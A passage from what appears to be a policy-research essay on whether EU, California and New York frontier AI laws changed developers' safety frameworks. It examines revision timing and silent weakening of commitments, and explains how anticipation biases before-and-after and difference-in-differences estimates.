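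xAI was not simply obeying whatever California had passed. In the same week it sued to block a different state law, also due to take effect in January, which requires AI companies to disclose their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint that the law would destroy trade secrets. Complying with SB 53 was probably much cheaper, since xAI already had most of the required document.

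Outsiders were also preparing for the rules. On 18 November 2025 METR updated a free template for a framework, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with either. A developer that used it would have drawn on both rules at once.

Microsoft revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* too late to anticipate SB 53, but almost eleven months before the RAISE Act's effective date. In the change log, the company described the revision as a "one year update" that followed the completion of the Code, RAISE and SB 53. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, and promised to run its first round of tests on any model that the EU, California or New York law covers.

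At that point the governor had not yet signed New York's amendments, so Microsoft was relying on a text that everyone expected to become law.

One of Microsoft's changes made its framework less demanding, which can happen when a law sets a minimum below a company's voluntary standard. The company had promised to discuss possible improvements every six months, and it now promises to do so at least every twelve. Microsoft wrote in its change log that it adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", and SB 53 requires only a yearly review.

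OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same title as Microsoft's document. OpenAI (2026) presented it on 28 May as an explanation of how its practices matched "emerging legal requirements", although SB 53 had already been in force for almost five months. The company says the document is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, remains the basis for its internal practice.

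The document was therefore late for California, unless the Preparedness Framework had met the state's requirement in the meantime. It also came after the EU's start date, but 66 days before the Commission could begin to impose fines.

The same is true of xAI's rewrite of 30 June 2026, 33 days before EU enforcement began. The company had signed the Code's safety and security chapter eleven months earlier. xAI (2026) now cited that chapter as the basis for its four main areas of risk, including harmful manipulation. It promised a full risk assessment at least once a year, a documented security goal, and incident reports to the authorities where the law requires them.

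But the rewrite also removed some of xAI's most definite promises. In December, xAI had said it would release a model only if the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In the new version, xAI replaced this limit with a general standard of whether the risk is acceptable. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. xAI did not explain publicly what it had changed or why, so its citations of the Code are strong evidence of where the new wording came from but weaker evidence of what prompted the rewrite.

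Companies' own statements provide few clear cases of anticipation. In the corpus, only Anthropic and xAI announced before 1 January 2026 that they had written something for SB 53, and only Microsoft has named the RAISE Act. OpenAI's and xAI's 2026 documents came after the EU rules became binding but before enforcement began.

### Companies whose timing merely fits

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025 and Google DeepMind on the 4th. G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere followed between the 6th and the 11th, and NVIDIA on the 17th. All but NVIDIA's were out by the end of the Paris summit on 11 February, the deadline in the Seoul commitments. The EU's duties were still six months away, and Microsoft traces its framework to the Seoul commitments, so the pledge explains these dates better than any law does.

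xAI's February framework was a draft. The company released the final version on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after announcing that it would sign part of the Code. The timing suggests a connection, but xAI gave no reason for the revision. The final version also weakened the company's promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. That is odd if xAI was preparing to follow the Code, since the Code is the only rule that calls for independent testing.

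DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, after SB 53 had passed but before it was signed. The passages Zhu quotes from the announcement, "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework", don't mention any law. DeepMind could not have had much time to work from SB 53's final wording, because the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard on 11 September included amendments made only six days earlier (*SB 53*, 2025). But the company could have prepared for the general idea of the law, which had been public for much longer.

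Some of DeepMind's changes loosened its commitments. It had defined one danger level partly by AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the figure and compared progress with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". When deciding whether to release a model, DeepMind could now consider how much risk the model added to that from competitors' models.

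These changes are consistent with the incentive to soften promises before SB 53 could make them enforceable, but also with other explanations. DeepMind was already subject to the EU's duties, and a company that has worked with a policy for seven months may find some of its details impractical.

Anthropic's policy of 4 December matches SB 53 more closely in content. It covers how employees can report breaches of the RSP and protects them from retaliation, and it appeared four weeks before the law's whistleblower protections took effect. But the RSP is the company's own voluntary policy. Anthropic might have wanted such a procedure without the law, or it might already have had one and been waiting for a good moment to publish it.

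Meta replaced its framework on 7 April 2026 with a much longer one, the "Advanced AI Scaling Framework". Zhu counted 57 new commitments, the most in any revision in the study. The new framework also allows Meta to release a model in the high-risk category if safeguards reduce the risk enough, which the first framework ruled out. Meta disclosed this change in its change log.

Nothing that Zhu reports from the change log connects Meta's new framework with a particular rule. An expansion this large would be expected if Meta were turning a voluntary outline into a document that lawyers could defend, and it came three months after SB 53 took effect and just after New York's governor signed the RAISE amendments. But Meta's first framework was also fourteen months old and may have been due for an update anyway.

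### Developers with no visible response

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA each have only one labelled version in the corpus, dated February 2025 or earlier. Neither the start of the EU's duties nor SB 53 led them to publish another by September 2026.

The five companies did not necessarily ignore the laws. Amazon and Cohere signed the Code and may have sent newer versions of their frameworks to the AI Office. Some of the five may not train models large enough to fall under the state laws. A company also has no need to change a framework that already meets a new rule.

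In the 94 days between SB 53's signing and its start date, when a reaction to the law would have been easiest to see, the corpus records new documents only from Anthropic and xAI. Among the other large developers, OpenAI's framework then dated from April 2025, Meta's and Microsoft's from February, and DeepMind's from the week before the signing. The lack of new documents from these four companies could mean that the law had no effect on them, that they had adapted earlier, or that it required little they had not already written down.

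### Reporting channels, outside testing and actual conduct

Evidence about what happens inside companies comes largely from the same documents. In February 2026 Microsoft wrote that employees could use existing channels to raise concerns about its framework anonymously and without retaliation. xAI's December framework also allowed anonymous reports. Neither document's date shows when the practice began.

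Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It released the reporting policy internally first and posted it publicly on 24 March, so a chronology based on public documents would date the change to March instead of February.

Developers' policies on outside testing have changed in different directions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the authority to request external review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Microsoft brings in qualified outsiders to evaluate models, but its own experts decide when. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped an explicit promise to keep enabling external research and government access. It kept a clause on third-party evaluation that it could apply at its discretion.

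A change to a company's written policy does not prove that its conduct changed. When Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its tracked risks, it wrote that it was still studying how to evaluate models for them. The addition would have little effect until those evaluations were ready. Microsoft also set no capability thresholds for these two risks, although it did for its other three categories.

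Companies also break their own policies, and outsiders rarely hear about it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported, in a review of its first year under the RSP, that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Someone comparing only the two versions would not have known that the company had missed the earlier deadline.

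### Preparing for New York

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, so it offers the best current opportunity to observe anticipatory compliance as it happens. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It is not publicly known whether any developer has registered early. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names the companies the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

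The state itself has made the most visible preparations. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would be deputy director of the office that runs the scheme. That month the Attorney General's office also publicised a portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry. In November the Attorney General's office announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, which was still hiring.

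Developers may have little new to publish under New York's RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The lack of new frameworks labelled "RAISE" is therefore weak evidence that companies are waiting for the act to apply before they comply.

The remaining work is mostly internal, such as preparing to meet the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Large developers must also pay assessments that fund the state's oversight. Because the regulator can still add rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, companies have some reason to put off settling the details.

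A company could already have shortened its internal deadline for reporting incidents without telling anyone. Outsiders may not find out after January either, because New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law.

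## Why does comparing practice before and after a law give a wrong answer?

Comparing developers' safety practices in 2025 with their practices in 2026 would give a wrong measure of SB 53's effect. Anthropic's compliance framework and xAI's renamed one both appeared in the second half of December 2025, so the comparison would count them as practice from before the law, even though each company had linked its document to SB 53. It would also credit the law with any improvements developers were going to make in 2026 anyway.

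### Two errors in opposite directions

Suppose a researcher scores large developers on how much of a checklist of safety practices they follow. Let T be the law's full effect: the gap between the score once everyone has adjusted to the law and the score had nobody proposed it. A share of that effect, a, arrives before the start date. Between the two measurements the score also rises by B for reasons unrelated to the law, such as demands from customers. The before-and-after difference is then

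(1 − a)T + B.

If T is 30 points, a is 0.6 and B is 10 points, the difference is 12 + 10 = 22 points. The researcher has missed 18 points that came early and wrongly included 10 points of background trend, so the estimate is 8 points too low. The two errors partly cancel, but the researcher can't tell how much, because the two measurements aren't enough to work out a or B. If a third of the effect had come early, the estimate would have been right by luck. If none of it had, the estimate would have been 40 points.

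The table shows scores that fit this example. It adds an earlier year and a group of companies outside the law.

| | Year 0, before anyone expects the law | Year 1, just before the start date | Year 2, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under the law | 30 | 58 | 80 |
| The same companies, had nobody proposed the law | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Companies outside the law | 20 | 30 | 40 |

A researcher who uses year 0 as the baseline gets 80 − 30 = 50, because the comparison includes two years of background trend. Averaging years 0 and 1 gives a baseline of 44 and an estimate of 36. The law's estimated effect is therefore 22, 36 or 50 points, depending on the baseline, when its real effect is 30.

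Early behaviour can also push the estimate up. Suppose that developers softened their promises before SB 53 could make them enforceable, which lowered the year 1 score to 35, five points below what it would have been without the law. The before-and-after difference would then be 45, but some of that apparent improvement would be companies recovering points they had lost because of the law. The patients in Alpert's study caused the same kind of overestimate by delaying prescriptions until Medicare would pay for them.

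### Subtracting what other companies did

Researchers usually remove a background trend with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among companies outside the law from the change among companies under it. Between years 1 and 2 this gives (80 − 58) − (40 − 30) = 12. This removes the trend, but 12 is further from 30 than the crude estimate of 22 was, because the trend had been offsetting part of the other error.

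The estimate of 12 is the law's later effect of 30 minus its early effect of 18. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, prove that under certain conditions the estimate always equals the later effect minus the early one. If everyone complied fully in advance, the estimate would therefore be zero and the law would appear unnecessary.

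The main condition, called "parallel trends", is that both groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody decided on the policy. Piccininni and colleagues also assume that a decision always leads to the policy, and that the decision affects later outcomes only through the policy itself. In their hypothetical example, the last assumption fails because the announcement of a policy sets off strikes with lasting effects on the economy.

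Both of these further assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. A legislature's decision doesn't always produce a law, as the veto of SB 1047 showed. And a developer that has published a framework would probably leave it online even if a court blocked the law the day before it took effect.

This second point changes what the 12 means. Suppose companies would have kept all their early changes after a last-minute repeal. Their year 2 score would then have been 50 + 18 = 68, so the law's taking effect added exactly 12 points. But 12 is the wrong answer for attribution, which requires comparing what developers did with what they would have done had nobody proposed the law.

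Piccininni and colleagues think much of the confusion in this literature comes from mixing up two questions. Researchers usually write the "no anticipation" assumption as a statement that a treatment cannot affect earlier outcomes, which is trivially true if causes come before their effects. But in practice they worry that people will act on the news of a decision. Piccininni and colleagues therefore recommend modeling the decision as a separate event.

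### Splitting Zhu's revisions by date

Zhu's record of changes to safety frameworks provides real data for a before-and-after comparison. For each material change to a commitment, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Meta disclosed in its change log that it had loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models, so Zhu coded that change as announced. Microsoft mentioned an adjusted "update cadence" in its log but didn't say that reviews would become less frequent, so Zhu coded that change as partially announced. Companies made other changes silently. In 2024, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause scaling whenever its safety procedures fell behind with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's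 account.

The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. The strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not. Eight of the revisions that Zhu traced came with an account. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced, so the strict rate is 64 percent and the lenient rate is 30 percent.

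xAI has never published an account of a revision, so it has no silent revision rate. Its four revisions do count towards a simpler measure, the share of changes to existing commitments that weaken them, remove them or move them to another document. Across all twelve traced revisions this weakening share is 230 of 306, or 75 percent.

Zhu also split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The table adds a second split at 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties began, calculated from Zhu's counts for each revision.

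| Cut-off | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Strict silence | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| 1 January 2026 | Weakening | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |
| 2 August 2025 | Strict silence | 68 of 121 (56%) | 184 of 271 (68%) |
| 2 August 2025 | Weakening | 78 of 90 (87%) | 152 of 216 (70%) |

Zhu says that so few revisions cannot support a causal claim, and draws neither of the conclusions that the first two rows might suggest. One is that SB 53's duty to justify material changes achieved nothing, because silence rose by 7 points. The other is that the law made companies a little more careful with their promises, because weakening fell by 6 points.

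The January cut-off is part of the problem because it may put some of the law's effects in the "before" group. That group includes DeepMind's revision of September 2025 and xAI's of December 2025. xAI's document named SB 53, so it is the clearest candidate for an effect of the law, and DeepMind's may be one too. Moving the cut-off to August puts both revisions in the "after" group, along with xAI's August version, and increases the fall in weakening from 6 points to 16.

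That doesn't make 16 the better estimate. Of the 90 changes in the August "before" group, 89 come from two revisions, Anthropic's of October 2024 and OpenAI's of April 2025. OpenAI's was more lopsided, with 30 of its 32 changes weakening a commitment. The "after" group covers nine revisions by six companies, not including OpenAI.

The January cut-off also compares different sets of companies. Only Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI have traced revisions on both sides of it, and their combined weakening share rose from 74 to 78 percent. The overall share fell because OpenAI appears only before January, while Meta, Microsoft and Naver, whose combined share is 60 percent, appear only after it. Strict silence barely changed for Anthropic and DeepMind together, from 61 to 63 percent, and most of its overall rise comes from the change in which companies were revising.

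Even for these companies, the average hides large differences. Under the same laws, Anthropic's weakening share rose from 82 to 93 percent, while DeepMind's fell from 74 to 38 percent.

Zhu's main counts also exclude seven of the nineteen revisions that have a version label. Five of the seven are Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu treats such revisions as having no silent changes, and four of the five date from 2026, so excluding them makes silent changes look more common in the later period than they were.

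Leaving out xAI has the opposite effect on both periods. If all its changes counted as silent, the strict rate would go from 69 to 72 percent, and the rise after January would shrink from 7 points to 3.

The weakening share also leaves out new commitments. With those included, weakenings fall from 57 percent of all material changes before January to 41 percent afterwards. Much of that larger fall comes from the 57 commitments Meta added in a single revision.

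### How reliable are the codes?

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Zhu used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass, reviewed a large part of the results, and then had the same model repeat the coding three times. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and on its direction, with scores of 0.92 or more on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

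Agreement on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was only about 0.6, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and the strict rate depends on that distinction.

The lenient rate depends even more on judgement. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partially announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. When the two other models coded the sample of fifty, the weakening share was 77 and 78 percent, compared with Zhu's 85. A 6-point difference between two periods is therefore about as large as the difference between two coders.

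Dating a law's effects from change logs instead of comparing the texts can also mislead researchers. On the strict measure, companies' accounts failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings but only 52 percent of strengthenings. A researcher relying on the logs would therefore see a larger share of what a company had tightened for a law than of what it had loosened. This difference almost disappears on the lenient measure, so companies usually mention the subject of a weakening but are vague about its direction.

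### Moving the cut-off back

If companies react before a law starts, the natural fix is to measure its effect from an earlier date, as Abadie (2021) recommends in a guide to synthetic controls. Researchers use this method to study a policy that affects one country or region. They build a weighted average of unaffected places that followed the same path as the affected one before the policy, and treat any later gap as the policy's effect. To study German reunification, for example, Abadie and colleagues compared West Germany with a mix of Austria (42 percent), the United States (22), Japan (16), Switzerland (11) and the Netherlands (9).

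When there are signs of anticipation, Abadie advises setting the date of the policy back to a time before anyone could have reacted. Going back too far is not necessarily harmful, because the method lets the effect vary from year to year, and years before any reaction should show an effect near zero. When Abadie dated reunification to 1980, ten years too early, the gap in West German incomes still opened around 1990. Many other statistical models assume that a policy has the same effect every year, so the extra years would dilute their estimates.

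Difference-in-differences can be corrected in a similar way. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, assume that nobody acts early, but they note that their 2021 method can relax this assumption to "limited anticipation". The researcher chooses how many periods before the start date the law could have had an effect, and assumes that it had no average effect any earlier. In the worked example, this means measuring from year 0, which gives the right answer, (80 − 30) − (40 − 20) = 30.

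This works because year 0 is free of anticipation and because, without the law, the two groups would have moved in parallel for two years. The second condition is harder to meet when the anticipation window is longer. Fenaroli (2026) explains in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* that the trends must be parallel throughout that window as well as after the start date.

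Frontier AI has no obvious date that separates "before" from "after". Using 14 November 2024, when the Code's first draft appeared, puts only one traced revision in the "before" group, Anthropic's of October 2024. The weakening share then falls by 9 points, from 82 to 73 percent. Two other defensible cut-offs give falls of 6 and 16 points. The differences between these results depend more on which companies are on each side of the cut-off than on any law.

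Even a baseline of October 2024 may reflect anticipation, because it came after the veto of SB 1047. A baseline before the AI Act was proposed in April 2021 would leave nothing to measure, because no developer had yet published a safety framework. Probably no one was preparing a framework for the AI Act in 2021, but choosing any later date requires a judgement about when companies began to take the coming rules seriously.

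Abadie also warns against short records. In his model, the possible bias shrinks as the number of periods before the policy grows, if the synthetic control tracks the affected unit closely. With few earlier periods, a mixture of other units can match the affected one by chance and then fail to predict it. Very long records can also be misleading if the underlying relationships have changed, and in AI they may change within a year or two. A framework written in 2023 for much weaker models may be a poor guide to how its author would have revised it in 2026 without the law.

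### Looking for companies that the laws leave alone

Every version of this method needs a comparison group. Meta is a poor one, even though it declined to sign the Code, because the AI Act binds it anyway, as METR notes, and it has had the same duties as its rivals under SB 53 since January 2026.

Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the Code, with the signatories could at most show what signing adds for companies already under the Act. In the revisions that signatories published after the EU's duties began, 130 of 177 changes to existing commitments (73 percent) were weakenings, compared with 11 of 24 (46 percent) for Meta. This difference more likely arose because Meta made one large revision for its own reasons and differs from the signatories in other ways than because signing the Code makes companies weaken their frameworks.

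Developers below the legal thresholds are a better comparison group in principle. Callaway and Sant'Anna say such a group must be large enough, and similar enough to the companies under the law that both would have changed in the same way without it. Small developers are probably too different from the largest ones, and many have never published a framework, so there is no text to compare.

Growth in model capabilities makes this problem worse, because companies above the thresholds tend to be those whose models are becoming more capable, and more capable models are a common reason to rewrite a framework. In the change log for its compliance framework, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic wrote that the March 2026 revision was meant to reflect the company's "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Anthropic would have needed that revision even without a law.

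Suppose the companies covered by the law would have gained 15 points a year without it, while the others gained 10. Over two years, the difference-in-differences estimate would be 10 points too high, at 40 instead of 30. Fenaroli describes the same problem in job training. If officials offer training to workers whose earnings have just dropped, those workers' earnings will tend to recover faster than other people's, even if the training is useless.

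The laws can also affect companies they don't cover. A small developer that uses METR's free template adopts much of the content of the Code and SB 53 without being subject to either. If such copying raised the uncovered companies' score by 12 points by year 2, the estimate would fall from 30 to 18. Abadie makes the same point about Austria, which has the largest weight in the comparison group for West Germany. If reunification also hurt Austria, the method would understate the damage to West Germany.

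Abadie advises dropping units that the policy may have affected, but the most similar companies are often the ones it has affected. A developer similar enough to Anthropic to be a good comparison probably reads the same laws, hires from the same pool of people and sells to the same customers.

Some small developers also expect to cross a threshold soon, so they may be preparing too. *Treatment Effects in Interactive Fixed Effects Models* (2020) suggests in a footnote that researchers may want to use only periods before the comparison group starts to anticipate treatment. For frontier AI, that would leave very little data. The developers most likely to cross a threshold are also the most similar to those already above it.

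Another approach is to compare companies that a law already covers with companies it will cover later. Callaway and Sant'Anna allow this when no suitable group stays permanently outside the policy. The approach suits policies that take effect in different places at different times. But New York's RAISE Act covers nearly the same large developers as California's law, so there are almost no developers still to come under their first state law who could serve as the comparison group.

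The most useful comparison group might be developers whose largest models fall between the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and California's of 10^26. If the EU's rules affected them and larger developers equally, comparing the two groups would cancel out that effect and leave SB 53's. Few companies are in that range, though, and they may not stay there long because computation keeps getting cheaper.

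A researcher might instead put every company and every start date into one regression. Callaway and Sant'Anna warn against the most common version, which compares newly covered companies partly with companies that were already under a rule. If the older rule's effect on those companies is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from its estimate of the newer rule's effect. The error can be large enough to make the estimate negative even if the policy helped every company it covered.

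### Too few companies to measure the noise

Even with a perfect comparison group, a standard significance test would be unreliable if only one company were under the law. The test uses the variation among the companies under a law to judge how far their average could have moved by chance. With only one company, the estimate fits that company exactly and leaves no variation to measure. The calculation then assumes that the company's practice has no randomness, so almost any result looks significant.

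Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) demonstrate this in *Inference with few treated units*, using simulated data in which a treatment has no effect. They compare a few treated units with 100 untreated ones, using a test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The actual rate is 84 percent with one treated unit, 22 percent with three and 15 percent with five. They stress that it could be higher in other settings.

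Better tests exist for small groups, but they need additional data. Some use many untreated units to estimate how much a treated one would normally vary, and others use a long record from before the treatment. Frontier AI has neither, since even Zhu's corpus covers only twelve developers over about three years.

A simple alternative is a placebo test, in which the researcher treats each comparison company in turn as if it were the one under the law, and checks whether the real estimate stands out from the false ones. With one company under the law and four outside it, the real estimate would be the largest of the five by chance 20 percent of the time, so no result from such a small group could reach the usual 5 percent standard.

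The same kind of test works for Zhu's split at 1 January. Eight revisions have an account, and there are 56 ways to label three of them "before" and five "after". In 11 of those, silence rises by at least as much as it actually did, so shuffling the dates at random would produce a rise at least this large about one time in five.

Abadie adds that no method can detect a small effect in a volatile measure. Even excluding a revision with only one change, the weakening share ranges from 25 percent in xAI's December 2025 version to 94 percent in OpenAI's April 2025 version. A law would have to change that share a lot before anyone could distinguish its effect from the ordinary differences between revisions.

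### Working with a range

Fenaroli doesn't try to rescue a single estimate. Her starting point is an identity:

later effect = difference-in-differences estimate + early effect − divergence,

where the divergence is how much faster the companies under the law would have improved than the others, without the law, between the two measurements. The researcher observes only the estimate. Without some limit on the early effect and the divergence, the data are compatible with any effect at all.

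Earlier trends don't settle the matter, because anticipation and divergence can produce the same scores. In the worked example, companies under the law gained 28 points between years 0 and 1, and the others gained 10. The extra 18 points could be early compliance, in which case the six observed scores fit an effect of 30. But the same scores could also mean that these companies were already improving faster. If that faster improvement would have continued for another year, the law's effect is 12 + 0 − 18 = −6, so the law made things slightly worse.

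Fenaroli extends an existing approach that limits the later divergence to some multiple of the largest divergence seen before the policy. Suppose the later divergence can be no larger than the earlier one, in either direction. If none of the 18 points was anticipation, the effect is between −6 and 30. If 9 of the points were anticipation, the earlier divergence was only 9, and the range narrows to between 12 and 30. If all 18 were, the effect must be 30. Accepting that some companies acted early can therefore make the conclusion firmer, because less of the earlier gap can be attributed to a difference in trends.

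When she applied this to prescription drug spending under Medicare Part D, she could use the two years between the law's announcement and its start to judge how large the early effect might be. The conclusion that Part D raised spending held as long as the later divergence was no larger than the largest earlier one, but a smaller divergence would overturn it than if nobody had anticipated the law.

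Her other example, a reform of school funding in New York City, is closer to the situation of AI developers. Years of litigation came before the reform, so people did not all learn of it at a single moment. She therefore could not calibrate the early effect from the dates. She relied on knowledge of the setting instead, and showed how the conclusion weakened as she allowed for more anticipation.

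A researcher studying SB 53 would have to do the same. Anthropic and xAI have said that they wrote documents for the law, which suggests the early effect was above zero but doesn't show how large it was.

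## Did voluntary pledges cause the changes that the laws later required?

Voluntary pledges are the main alternative to the laws as an explanation for why developers published safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and seven other developers did so around the Seoul deadline in February 2025, before any of the laws applied.

That timing is hard to explain without the pledge. The companies that published frameworks after Seoul also included Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi, which had less reason than American developers to worry about a Californian bill. But the pledge wasn't enough on its own. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the 16 original Seoul signatories, six of which have no framework in Zhu's corpus: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology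 Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of the six may have unpublished frameworks, but they had promised to publish them.

Anthropic also credits its own example, writing in February 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It added that the RSP had changed its own practices. To meet the policy's third safety level, ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material, mainly on chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

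This is better evidence that the pledges caused changes than any publication date, because it describes what a company did when none of the four rules applied yet. SB 53 also lets developers choose their own safeguards. But the account is Anthropic's own, and a company worried about its reputation might have blocked such requests without a written policy.

### Were the pledges a response to expected laws?

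Companies may have made the pledges in anticipation of laws. Wang and colleagues note that the companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they were already thinking about such regulations. The EU had proposed its AI Act two years earlier. A company might have signed hoping to avoid a stricter law, the motive that Maxwell and colleagues modelled for polluting firms.

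Anthropic says it hoped that frameworks like its own would become industry standards or inform future laws, which is nearly the opposite of trying to prevent a law. But a company with either motive would have had less reason to make a pledge if nobody had thought governments might regulate AI.

The two explanations can both be true. Expected regulation may have led companies to sign the Seoul pledge, and the pledge may then have determined when they published. In that case, credit for the frameworks of February 2025 would go to the general expectation of regulation, and little of it to SB 53, which its sponsor introduced only a month before the deadline.

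The most direct evidence for separating the causes would be dated internal documents recording who asked for a framework and why. Researchers could also check whether companies loosened their promises when a law became less likely, or whether they kept promises on subjects that no pending law covered.

Wang and colleagues' scores allow a rough version of that last check. The White House commitments included rewards for outsiders who find flaws in AI systems, which are not among the main duties in the AI laws. Companies scored only 34 percent on average for this commitment, but they scored even lower on the security of model weights, which the state laws require companies' frameworks to cover. The low score for rewards is therefore not good evidence that pledges achieve little without a law behind them. Cost and secrecy probably explain this pattern better than expected regulation does.

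According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication to their safety frameworks in 2025. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but the state laws do not. A pledge could therefore explain why a framework exists, while a rule could explain some of what is in it.

### How well did companies keep their promises?

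Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They used only evidence the companies had made public by the end of that year. Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple, the last to sign. Two researchers scored each item separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the items and settled the rest by discussion.

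Companies earned some points easily. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, but half of the companies made no audio or visual models, so they met most of these indicators automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which customers want to know about anyway.

The paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17 and 23 percent. The difference comes from Palantir, which meets none of the three indicators according to the text but all three according to the table. Low scores may also reflect secrecy, since companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements.

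These scores measure how closely a company's conduct matched the pledge, whatever the reason. Some of the evidence search went back to the beginning of 2023, about half a year before the first companies signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments fit the early signatories' businesses better. They recommend that companies publish a report after making such a pledge, partly to establish whether it led them to do anything they would not have done otherwise.

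In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, so the quality of those frameworks matters as well as their dates. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

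The criteria come from other industries rather than from the Seoul pledge, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company kept 18 percent of its promise. The scores also measure whether a commitment is present, not whether the company follows it. But they suggest that companies met the deadline with documents that left them a lot of freedom. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The 54 percent figure makes it harder to argue that firmer promises were impossible.

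The evidence that voluntary pledges were fading before SB 53 took effect is weaker than it first looks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The index's average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025.

However, 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also made some of the others stricter and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Among the companies scored in both years, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon's fell by only 2. Mistral had submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for its disclosures themselves.

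A disclosure that a company makes one year and drops the next is clearer evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies. Most of that difference came from information on how people may use the models, so it doesn't suggest that the Code improved safety testing.

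### Does a law mainly stop promises from eroding?

A law that copies existing practice could still matter if companies would otherwise have abandoned that practice. Anthropic (2025) made this argument when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It warned that without the law, developers with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. When it published its compliance framework that December, Anthropic wrote that the law prevented developers from abandoning these commitments "quietly".

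If the argument is right, a successful law could appear to do nothing. Suppose a developer scores 60 on a checklist of safety practices when a law takes effect, and without the law, competition would have pulled the score down to 45 a year later. If the score stays at 60 because of the law, a before-and-after comparison shows no effect, although the law has prevented a 15-point drop. If the score falls to 52, the comparison shows an 8-point drop, although the score would have fallen another 7 points without the law.

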